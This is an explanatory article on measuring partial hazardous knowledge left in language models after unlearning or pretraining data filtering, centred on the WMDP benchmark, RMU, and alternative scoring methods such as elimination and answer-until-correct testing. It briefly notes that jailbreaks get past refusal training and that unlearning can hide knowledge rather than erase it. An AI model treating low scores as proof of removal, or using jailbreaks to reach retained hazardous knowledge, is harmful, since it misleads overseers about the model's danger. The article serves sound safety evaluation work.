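# Measuring Partial Residual Knowledge in AI Models

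## Hazardous-knowledge tests and the removal of knowledge from models

Residual knowledge is knowledge that remains in an artificial intelligence model after someone has tried to remove it. It can be complete or partial. Knowledge is partial when the model can favour the right answer to a question or rule out some wrong ones, but cannot give the right answer reliably. The subject mostly concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Some of that text could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and models absorb some of this material. Developers who try to remove it usually check whether it is gone with a multiple-choice test.

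### Why developers remove knowledge, and how

The most common safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. Users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and the model can then reveal that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* for removing the knowledge, so that a jailbroken model cannot output it.

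*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) groups safeguards by what they change. Refusal training changes a model's outputs, unlearning changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and filtering changes the text it learns from.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. One method is Li and colleagues' Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. RMU trains the model further. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at one early layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them very large, so that later layers can do little with them. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, it penalises any drift from the original model's activations. A weighting factor balances these two goals, and the training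 changes only three layers.

Developers can also filter out hazardous documents before training, then train a model from scratch on the remaining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list typical of the hazardous biology literature. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training collection. A milder version used a second program to review the flagged documents and restore harmless ones, but only for the last stage of training. The screening took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

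Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect from similar work at Anthropic. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so there was little room for a larger drop. Filtering may have a larger effect in bigger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more as the models grew.

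Both methods have drawbacks. Unlearning works on an existing model, but Chen and colleagues note that current methods can struggle to remove harmful content fully without damaging other abilities. Filtering requires the developer to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user puts into the prompt. But the model should not have that knowledge itself, so filtered models are a useful reference for how a model without the knowledge behaves.

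### The WMDP benchmark

Most of this work relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cover cybersecurity and 408 cover chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

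The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public exam on how to make weapons would itself be a hazard. Its questions instead cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as prerequisites, neighbouring topics, or single components of a larger task. The team removed anything its experts judged sensitive, and used 122 biology questions that were too hazardous to publish as a check on the proxy. A model's accuracy on this private set was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks accuracy on the more dangerous ones, though it comes from one model and one subject.

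Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan, but that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Developers rely on the second inference when they declare a removal successful.

### How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

To illustrate the score with a harmless example, suppose a developer has tried to remove knowledge of Central Asian geography from a model, and then asks it for the capital of Kazakhstan. The options are (A) Almaty, (B) Astana, (C) Bishkek and (D) Tashkent. The right answer is Astana. Almaty was the capital until 1997, and Bishkek and Tashkent are the capitals of neighbouring countries.

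1. The testing software gives the model the question and the four options, followed by a cue for the answer.
2. The model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next. There are tens of thousands of these. The software keeps the logits for the letters A, B, C and D and ignores the others. Say they are 5.0, 4.9, 2.5 and 2.5.
3. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the four logits into option probabilities, which sum to one. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For option A:

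   p(A) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B) + e^z(C) + e^z(D))

   where z(A) is the logit for A, and so on. The result is 0.48 for Almaty, 0.44 for Astana and 0.04 each for Bishkek and Tashkent.
4. The software takes the option with the largest probability as the model's answer. Here that is Almaty, and the model gets no mark.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and an option whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The conversion keeps the options in the same order, so a tester who wants only the top answer can skip step 3 and take the largest logit directly, as Li and colleagues did.

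*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) defines top-answer accuracy as the share of questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. A model that guesses at random among four options will score about 25%.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The software measures how well each complete answer fits the question, corrects for length, and picks the best fit. Their filtered models scored at chance in this format.

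### The 2024 result and how developers use WMDP now

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and tested them on WMDP. They also tested the models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, to see what else they had lost.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cyber, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
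| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The three older unlearning methods that the researchers tried on Zephyr-7B removed less hazardous knowledge than the newer method and did more damage to the model's general ability. The researchers did not try to unlearn the chemistry material because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

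The Center for AI Safety announced an earlier release, with 4,157 questions and a forerunner of RMU called CUT, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It wrote that unlearning reduced WMDP scores to random chance and left general accuracy "nearly untouched". The results in the table support the claim about general accuracy for the MMLU average, but less well for subjects close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security.

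The final biology scores are close to chance but above it. Random guessing on 1,273 questions would almost never score more than four percentage points away from 25%, and all three models finished further above 25% than that. The surplus does not necessarily reflect knowledge of biology, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore also tested on a reduced set, which excluded the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone.

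Researchers still judge new unlearning methods in much the same way. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* and *UnlearningSoup*, both from autumn 2026, look for low accuracy on WMDP and high accuracy on MMLU, and *UnlearningSoup* still uses Zephyr-7B as its starting model. A known problem is that the hazardous text Li and colleagues supplied for methods to unlearn does not cover all the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) reports that for only 46.1% of the cyber questions did any distinctive word from the correct answer appear in that text. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of the matches were coincidental. A method can therefore erase everything in the supplied text and leave a model able to answer a good part of the test from what it learned elsewhere.

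Companies also use the same questions to measure how much hazardous knowledge a new model has. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) uses WMDP to measure recall and reports 82% in biology and 71% in chemistry, alongside results from harder laboratory tests and a study with human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) lists 91% in biology and 90% in chemistry, against human baselines of 61% and 43%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) lists 90.0% in biology, 85.3% in chemistry and 90.1% in cyber, measured without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

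WMDP can barely distinguish between the strongest models, since they answer nearly every question correctly. Evaluating removal depends on the low end of the scale, where the whole judgement rests on a few points above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Four states of knowledge

The earlier geography question can be extended to four hypothetical developers who have each tried to remove the same knowledge from their own model. The partial model in the table below is the one from the worked example.

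| Model | Almaty | Astana (correct) | Bishkek | Tashkent | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Right |
| Partial | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Wrong |
| Blank | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 | Wrong |
| Misinformed | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Wrong |

The informed model has full knowledge, so the attempt to remove that knowledge failed. It puts nearly all of its probability on the right answer and would still do so if the tester shuffled the options or reworded the question.

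The partial model assigns very little probability to Bishkek and Tashkent and about equal probability to the other two answers. A small change in wording might change its answer to Astana.

The blank model has no knowledge of the matter. Its probabilities are almost flat, but a model that favoured the letter D would also have no knowledge if that preference were unrelated to the position of the right answer. Over many questions, it would be right about a quarter of the time by chance.

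The misinformed model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. On questions like this one it will score below chance, which is worse than the blank model. It may have learned from old text that Almaty is the capital, or the removal attempt may have introduced the error.

Top-answer accuracy gives the last three models the same mark, although someone who could see their probabilities would learn quite different things from them.

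These four states describe what a model shows on a test, which can differ from what it knows. A model that doesn't show a piece of knowledge may never have learned it, may have had it erased by training, or may still hold it. Li and colleagues wrote that their own method, RMU, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it alters only three layers. In one of their experiments, further training on cybersecurity text brought an unlearned model's score back up. The way a tester collects answers can also hide knowledge. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may still give a sensitive answer non-negligible probability, which a test of only its most likely response would miss.

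The partial model's 0.44 probability for Astana has at least two explanations. It may reflect all that is left of what the model once knew about Kazakhstan. Or the model may still retain the full answer while interference suppresses most of it, in which case the figure understates what someone could extract. The option probabilities on this one question are the same in both cases.

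## What top-answer accuracy records and what it discards

Top-answer accuracy records only whether a model's first choice was right. It discards the probability of the correct option, the order of the other options and the gap in probability between the first and second choices. This causes problems when checking whether knowledge was removed from a model, because models with different kinds of knowledge can get the same score, and a model with a good deal of partial knowledge can score no better than a model with none.

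### Four example models

The table below gives a general version of the four hypothetical models from the Kazakhstan question. Option A is now always correct, and B is the most tempting distractor. The knowing, half-knowing and ignorant models correspond to the informed, partial and blank models in that question.

| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
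| Half-knowing | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ignorant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 on average, if the tester breaks ties at random |
| Misinformed | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The half-knowing model comes very close to answering correctly. Adding 0.05 to its logit for A would change its answer, whereas the misinformed model would need an increase of about 3.8, yet both score zero on this question. If every question on a test produced these same numbers, the half-knowing model would score 0%, below the ignorant model's score of about 25%.

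Top-answer accuracy also discards information when the model answers correctly. A model that gave the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.26, and slightly less to each of the other options, would get the same full mark as a model that knows the answer.

### How different kinds of knowledge give the same score

Suppose a model scores 33% on a test with four options per question. It may be able to rule out one distractor every time and then choose at random among the other three, which gives 1/3. Or it may know one answer in nine and guess blindly at the rest:

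1/9 + (8/9 × 1/4) = 1/3

A developer would want to distinguish a model that has kept a few facts intact from one that has a faint knowledge of the whole subject.

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer outright or has no idea. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports a chance-adjusted accuracy alongside the ordinary one, using the formula (accuracy − c)/(1 − c), where c is the score expected from guessing. With four options, an accuracy of 33.3% becomes 0.11, which means that the model knows one answer in nine only if that assumption holds.

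Teachers have used an equivalent rule since 1924. They divide the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options and subtract the result from the number of right answers. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) include this rule among the 21 scoring methods they collected from 258 sources in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*. They point out that most examinees probably have some partial knowledge and make informed guesses. But none of the 21 methods would distinguish the two models above. When every question has four options and must be answered, all of these scores depend only on the number of right answers, which is the same for both models.

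The ambiguity affects published results. After unlearning, the Mixtral model that Li and colleagues tested scored 34.0% on the WMDP biology questions. The formula reads this as knowledge of 12% of the answers. A model that could rule out one distractor on every question, and nothing more, would be expected to score 33.3%, which is too close to tell apart. (Some of the surplus may also come from cues such as the length of the options.)

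*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models gain marks by elimination. The researchers took questions on the same passage or topic, pooled all their options into one list, and asked models to match each question to its answer. Five questions with four options each make a list of twenty. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that had been picking the least implausible of four options may lose marks, because the list contains plausible answers to other questions. The researchers call the drop in accuracy the "elimination credit". On QuALITY, a reading test, it ranged from 3 points for the strongest model to 24 points for the weakest.

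When the researchers kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as on the ordinary test. The longer list alone was therefore not enough to cause the drop.

Their results on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, include two models that scored close to the range that matters for removal. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.1% and 31.6% in the ordinary format, practically a tie, but 29.9% and 23.4% with pooled options. The models therefore differ in some way that the ordinary format did not show, although it is hard to say exactly how. A model could keep its pooled score up without knowing the answer by working out which four options belong to a question and guessing among them.

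### How knowledge can leave the score at chance

Suppose a version of the half-knowing model always scores A and B close together and well above C and D, but puts A first on only a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy is 25%, and its chance-adjusted accuracy is zero. A tester who looked only at these figures would conclude that the removal had succeeded.

Top-two accuracy is the share of questions on which the model assigns the correct option its highest or second-highest probability. This model scores 100%, while a model with no relevant knowledge would score 50%.

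| What the model knows | Accuracy | Top-two accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 50% |
| One answer in nine, and nothing about the rest | 33% | 56% |
| One distractor to rule out on every question | 33% | 67% |
| Two distractors to rule out on every question, with the remaining distractor usually ahead of the right answer | 25% | 100% |

The middle two rows show that top-two accuracy also helps with blurring, since it separates two models that accuracy puts level.

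The last row describes an unusual model. It would score 50% if it chose at random between its two leading options, so something must make it favour the distractor. The distractor may match a common mistake, as test writers try to ensure. An unlearning method might also lower the correct option's ranking just enough that it is no longer first. Accuracy alone cannot show how often this happens. The inference from a low score to missing knowledge, which Li and colleagues described as likely rather than certain, therefore needs support from another measurement.

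Research on people suggests that the discarded information is useful. *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys, 1978) describes an experiment that controlled how much partial information each examinee had. It compared right-or-wrong marking with two alternatives, in which examinees either ranked the options or gave each one a probability. Both alternatives were more reliable. A second experiment, which used vocabulary questions, gave the same result.

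Schools and universities rarely use such methods. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) suggest that this is because the methods can make students anxious, and see no reason to avoid the methods when testing language models. They recommend that researchers borrow several methods from education, including probability scoring and elimination scoring.

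### How much knowledge fits inside the margin of error

Even a model that guesses blindly will rarely score exactly 25%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the writers could have asked. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a score of 25% on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points and the interval is plus or minus 2.4 points.

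A model that fully knew about 38 of the answers (3%) and guessed at the rest would score 27.25% on average. Blind guessing often produces scores between 22.6% and 27.4%, so a tester would miss this knowledge slightly more than half the time.

Partial knowledge is much harder to detect than full knowledge. Knowing an answer raises the expected mark on that question from 0.25 to 1, while ruling out one distractor raises it only from 0.25 to 0.33. Ruling out one distractor on each of nine questions therefore raises the expected score as much as knowing one answer. The table applies this calculation to each part of WMDP. Its last two columns show how much a model could know before its expected score moved outside the margin of error around 25%.

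| Subject | Questions | Margin of error at 25% | Answers fully known | Or questions with one distractor ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | ±2.4 points | 3% | 29% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±1.9 points | 3% | 23% |
| Chemistry | 408 | ±4.2 points | 6% | 50% |

In chemistry, a model could rule out a wrong answer on half of the questions and still look like a guesser.

Some developers publish these margins. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four models on WMDP and gives 95% intervals of about two points either way in biology and more than four in chemistry. The true uncertainty may be larger. Miller warns that the simple formula assumes independent questions, and found that the correct standard error was about three times as large on one reading test with many questions per passage. WMDP questions on closely related topics could cause a milder version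 of this problem.

Scoring only the top answer also adds noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's probability for the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Averaging those probabilities gives a variance of 1/12 per question, while rounding each one to right or wrong gives 1/4, so the rounded score needs three times as many questions to reach the same precision. Rounding can also shift the result. If the probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1, their average is 67%, but the top answer is right 75% of the time.

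### What each step from likelihood to accuracy loses

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this loss step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), while studying a different problem. They wanted to know why developers could use the amount of computing spent on training a model to predict its general skill at predicting text, but not its score on a particular multiple-choice test. They examined five families of models on twelve well-known benchmarks. The models were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters.

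They followed the score on each question through the following steps:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log-likelihood, which measures how probable that answer is among everything the model could have written.
2. Undoing the logarithm turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester converts this into an option probability, which takes only the listed options into account.
4. The tester marks the top answer right or wrong.

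At each step, the researchers calculated how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. The second step did not change the ranking of models. The share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40% after the third step and fell further after the fourth. The same ordering held for most combinations of benchmark and model family.

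The wrong options were the cause, because the score depends only on the correct answer up to the second step. After that, it also depends on how much probability each distractor gets, which varies from model to model. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a correct option with a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the full 0.6. These effects do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one distractor to another changes the mark only when one of them is close to the lead.

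The study did not involve unlearning, and a score that tracks computing power closely is not necessarily a better measure of knowledge. A larger model may assign an answer a higher probability because its wording is natural, without knowing that it is true. Still, much of the information was lost in the third step, before a top answer was chosen, so a tester who records option probabilities instead of accuracy recovers only part of it.

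### Select-all questions and partial credit

Some newer tests of hazardous knowledge ask the examinee to select every correct statement from a list. The Virology Capabilities Test uses this format for questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the July 2026 version has 279 questions with four to ten statements each, and 107 of the questions are text-only. A response earns a mark only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On the text-only questions, human experts scored 21.1%, and the best of the thirteen models Reflection AI compared scored 56.4%.

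The format makes guessing nearly useless. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a blind guesser scores far below 25%. But all-or-nothing marking discards even more partial knowledge than ordinary multiple choice. If an examinee judges each of six statements correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right is 0.77⁶, or 21%. Experts who score 21% may therefore still judge most individual statements correctly.

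Counting a question as correct only when every statement in it is judged correctly can make unlearning look more thorough than it was. If an unlearning method reduced a model's accuracy on individual statements from 90% to 70%, its score on six-statement questions would fall from 53% to 12%. A fair amount of knowledge would still remain, since random guessing would score 50% on individual statements and less than 2% on whole questions.

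Results from real models show a similar gap. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on select-all questions about subjects such as law and biomedicine. The best model, OpenAI's o3, gave a perfect response to only 41.8% of questions, but 87.5% of the options it selected were correct, and it found 81.2% of the correct options. Most models selected too few options. Telling three models how many to select raised their average rate of perfect responses from 33% to 54% but hardly changed the share of selected options that were correct. This suggests that a good part of the penalty from all-or-nothing marking came from uncertainty about the number of correct options.

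Partial credit can also separate models that score about the same under all-or-nothing marking. In *INS-ActBench*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) marked the same answers to actuarial case questions both ways. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-35B scored 21.0% and 20.2% under all-or-nothing marking, but 31.2% and 40.0% with partial credit. The order also changed at the top of the table, where GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by less than a point without partial credit but trailed it by five points with it.

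Choosing how much credit to give is difficult. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, applied 41 published scoring methods to dental students' existing answers. On questions where students marked each statement true or false, the average score was 0.51 with all-or-nothing marking and 0.86 with equal credit for each statement. Other methods gave averages from 0.02 to 0.96 for the same answers. A student who guesses on every statement will earn about half the credit under the equal-credit rule, so the higher figures also need a different baseline.

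There is no agreed standard for awarding partial credit. In *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items*, Smith, Abdulkader and colleagues propose having experts decide which combinations of answers deserve any credit, then analyzing students' responses to determine how much. They report better measurement properties on a physics test taken at six American universities. The method would be harder to apply to an unlearned model, because response patterns that deserve credit in students may not indicate the same knowledge in a model.

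## Elimination testing and answering until correct

In an elimination test, the examinee marks the options that seem wrong instead of choosing the one that seems right. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the format in 1953 and studied it with John Milholland and Frank Womer in 1956. Wilcox, in *Estimating the Validity of a Multiple-Choice Test Item Having k Correct Alternatives*, credits the 1956 study with the first empirical evidence that people have partial information when they answer test questions. Eliminating three of four options amounts to choosing an answer, but if the examinee eliminates only one or two, the test records a partial judgment that an ordinary test would miss.

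### Coombs's scoring rule

Coombs's rule gives one point for each distractor eliminated and takes away n − 1 points for eliminating the right answer, where n is the number of options. With four options the penalty is three points, so scores for a question range from −3 to +3.

Suppose an examinee thinks that an option has probability p of being right. Eliminating it gains one point with probability 1 − p and loses n − 1 points with probability p, so the expected gain is

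(1 − p) × 1 − p × (n − 1) = 1 − np

For an examinee with no knowledge, p is 1/n and the expected gain from eliminating an option is zero. The score is a sum over the options, so the expected gain stays zero however many the examinee eliminates. The expected gain is positive when p is below 1/n. The best policy is therefore to eliminate every option that seems to have a probability below 1/n of being correct (25% on a question with four options) and to leave the rest.

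The half-knowing model from the previous section gave 0.45 to the right answer, A, 0.47 to B, and 0.04 each to C and D. Under the best policy, it eliminates C and D and scores +2. The knowing model eliminates all three distractors and scores +3. The ignorant model scores zero if it leaves the question blank and averages zero if it eliminates options at random. The misinformed model gives only B more than 25%, so it eliminates A, C and D. It gains two points for C and D but loses three for A, so it scores −1.

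Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, analysed six ways of answering and scoring, and showed that misinformation always lowers an examinee's expected score below that of complete ignorance. The size of the penalty depends on the rule. Coombs's rule gives its lowest score, −3, to an examinee who eliminates only the right answer, being sure that it is wrong and unsure about the other options. An unlearning method could produce this pattern if it lowered the probability of the right answer and left the distractors equally likely. A model with no relevant knowledge could not single out the right answer so regularly, so an average well below zero would show that the model had retained some information about the answers, or had learned something false.

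A weakness of the rule is that it treats an option at 0.24 the same as one at 0.04. A model with probabilities of 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24 would also score +2 if the right answer were one of the first two. The score on one question is therefore weak evidence of what the model knows. Over many questions, the scores from slight preferences unrelated to the truth should average out to zero.

In *A Subset Selection Technique for Scoring Items on a Multiple Choice Test*, Gibbons, Olkin and Sobel (1979) reversed elimination testing by letting the examinee choose any set of options that seemed to contain the answer. Conformal prediction sets, covered in a later section, are a calibrated form of the same idea.

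### Answering until correct

In an answer-until-correct test, the examinee picks an option, learns whether it is right, and keeps picking until they find the right one. A common score is (r − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the total number of options and r is the number still available when the examinee picks the right one. With four options, success on the first try scores 1, on the second 2/3, on the third 1/3 and on the last 0.

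If the examinee tries the options from most to least probable, the number of tries is the rank of the right answer. The half-knowing model needs two tries, and the misinformed model needs four because it gave A the lowest probability.

| Model | Options eliminated | Coombs score | Tries needed | Answer-until-correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | B, C, D | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-knowing | C, D | +2 | 2 | 2/3 |
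| Ignorant | None, or some at random | 0 on average | 2.5 on average | 1/2 on average |
| Misinformed | A, C, D | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The score does not reflect the size of the gaps between options. A right answer with a probability of 0.45 behind a distractor at 0.47 scores 2/3, and so does a right answer at 0.05 behind a distractor at 0.93, because both rank second.

The number of tries can also show how much partial knowledge lies behind a given accuracy. Wilcox assumes that an examinee rules out some distractors through partial information and then guesses at random among the options that remain. Under this assumption, only an examinee who has ruled out nothing will ever need four tries, and that will happen a quarter of the time. Multiplying the share of four-try questions by four therefore gives the share on which the examinee knew nothing. The other shares follow in the same way. If P1 to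 P4 are the shares of questions that took one to four tries, then:

- the examinee ruled out nothing on 4 × P4 of the questions
- the examinee ruled out one distractor on 3 × (P3 − P4)
- the examinee ruled out two distractors on 2 × (P2 − P3)
- the examinee knew the answer on P1 − P2.

Suppose an unlearned model finds the right answer on the first try on 34% of questions, on the second on 30%, on the third on 22% and on the fourth on 14%. According to the formulas, the model has no knowledge on 56% of the questions, can rule out one distractor on 24%, can rule out two on 16% and has full knowledge on 4%. The usual correction for guessing would give only a single estimate, that the model fully knows 12% of the answers, as it did for the Mixtral model.

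Wilcox designed the method for many people answering one question, but the arithmetic is the same for one model answering many questions. The method's assumption can be tested, because if it holds, the share of questions first answered correctly on each try should never rise from one try to the next. If the right answer came second more often than first, something would be lowering its rank, and Wilcox knew of no reasonable way to model misinformation and partial information together.

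### How much partial knowledge each format can detect

The next table covers the kinds of knowledge compared in the previous section, for a model that follows the best policy in each format.

| What the model knows | Accuracy | Coombs score per question | Answer-until-correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| One answer in nine, and nothing about the rest | 33% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
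| One distractor to rule out on every question | 33% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Two distractors to rule out on every question, with the remaining distractor usually ahead of the right answer | 25% | 2.00 | 0.75 |

Both formats separate the two models with 33% accuracy, and both expose the last model.

Both formats can also detect smaller amounts of partial knowledge than ordinary accuracy can. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a model that eliminated options blindly would average within 0.11 points of zero about 95% of the time or more. Ruling out one distractor earns a full point, so a model that could do this on 11% of the questions would be expected to reach the edge of that margin. The corresponding figure is 12% for answering until correct and 29% for ordinary accuracy. Neither format is better than accuracy at detecting answers that a model fully knows. A model would have to know about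 4% of the answers for either format to detect it, compared with 3% for accuracy.

### Evidence from human examinees

Real examinees may not follow the best policy, because they may be too cautious or misjudge what they know. In a large study, *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997) compared seven testing methods on tests from four subject areas. They gave each method to a different group of people and judged the results on six criteria. Examinees made surprisingly heavy use of the extra ways to respond. No method was best on every test, because the results depended on the subject. More able examinees were, on average, better judges of how much they knew, so they could gain more from the new methods. A score on such a test therefore reflects self-judgement as well as knowledge of the subject.

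Some smaller studies report gains in reliability, which is how consistently a test ranks the people who take it. Bradbard and Green (1986), in *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests*, used Coombs's rule for five tests in a statistics course with 29 students. They compared the results with estimates of what the students would have scored on standard tests. Guessing appeared to fall, and fell further as the course went on. Reliability rose modestly, but it did not improve further as guessing fell between the first and last exams. The study is weak evidence because the class was small and the comparison scores were simulated.

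*MCQ – Oust the Incorrect*, a short note on a 60-question verbal comprehension test, reports a larger gain. The scoring rule gave one point for each wrong option the examinee eliminated, but zero for the whole question if they eliminated the right answer. Reliability rose from 0.91 to 0.95, which is equivalent to adding 50 questions, according to the note.

*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed comparison, using real exams taken by 683 medical students in two courses at KU Leuven in Belgium. One exam had 40 questions and the other 80, all with five options. First-year master's students took the paediatrics exam as an elimination test and the gynaecology exam with negative marking, which gives one mark for a right answer and takes away a quarter of a mark for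 a wrong one. Second-year students did the reverse. Year of study could therefore explain a difference between the two methods in one course, but is unlikely to explain the same difference in both.

Students used the elimination format to express doubt on 14.7% to 18.7% of questions, usually between two options. The share of questions they left blank was on average 5.3 percentage points lower than under negative marking, and the share they gave a single answer was 11.2 points lower. The researchers interpret the fall in single answers as indirect evidence of less guessing. After they accounted for the students' grades, gender and exam date, the format had no significant effect on the average score.

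Vanderoost and colleagues modified Coombs's original rule because earlier studies had found that it raised grades. In their version, a student who eliminates the right answer loses a quarter of a mark, however many distractors they also eliminate. A student who correctly eliminates three of the four distractors gets 3/8 of a mark, the same as the expected score from guessing between the two remaining options. Coombs's rule, rescaled so that a perfect response gets one mark, would give 3/4 for the same eliminations and still only 3/8 on average for the guess. The original rule is better for testing a model for residual knowledge, because it rewards reporting partial knowledge more than guessing, and generous grades are not a concern there.

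A tester can also analyse the responses with a statistical model instead of adding up points. *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* (2019) applies the partial credit model, which estimates a person's ability from ordered levels of success on each question. The paper argues that these levels give more accurate estimates of ability than right-or-wrong scoring does, and illustrates the method with an undergraduate engineering exam.

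Answering until correct has been used less. In *Partial Credit in Answer-Until-Correct Multiple-Choice Tests Deployed in a Classroom Setting*, Slepkov and Godfrey (2019) describe its classroom use as extremely limited, although it makes partial credit easy to award.

### Elimination tests on language models

The broadest test of these formats on language models is *Check The Scoreboard* (Balepur et al., 2026), which compared ordinary accuracy with six other scoring schemes. It tested 31 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). Two of the schemes used elimination and one used answering until correct. The others were negative marking with the option to abstain, confidence-based marking, and a scheme in which the model gave a probability for every option. The prompt included the scoring rules. Models wrote out their responses, so the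 study measured what they reported about the options and did not read their option probabilities directly.

The first elimination scheme awarded the share of distractors eliminated, or zero if the model eliminated the right answer. This rule rewards blind elimination, since eliminating two of four options at random scores 1/3 on average. The second scheme was Coombs's rule divided by n − 1, so that a perfect response scored 1 and blind elimination averaged zero. However, the penalty stated in the prompt was n points instead of n − 1. A model that took this penalty literally would have been slightly too cautious, eliminating only options with less than a 20% chance of being correct on a four-option question.

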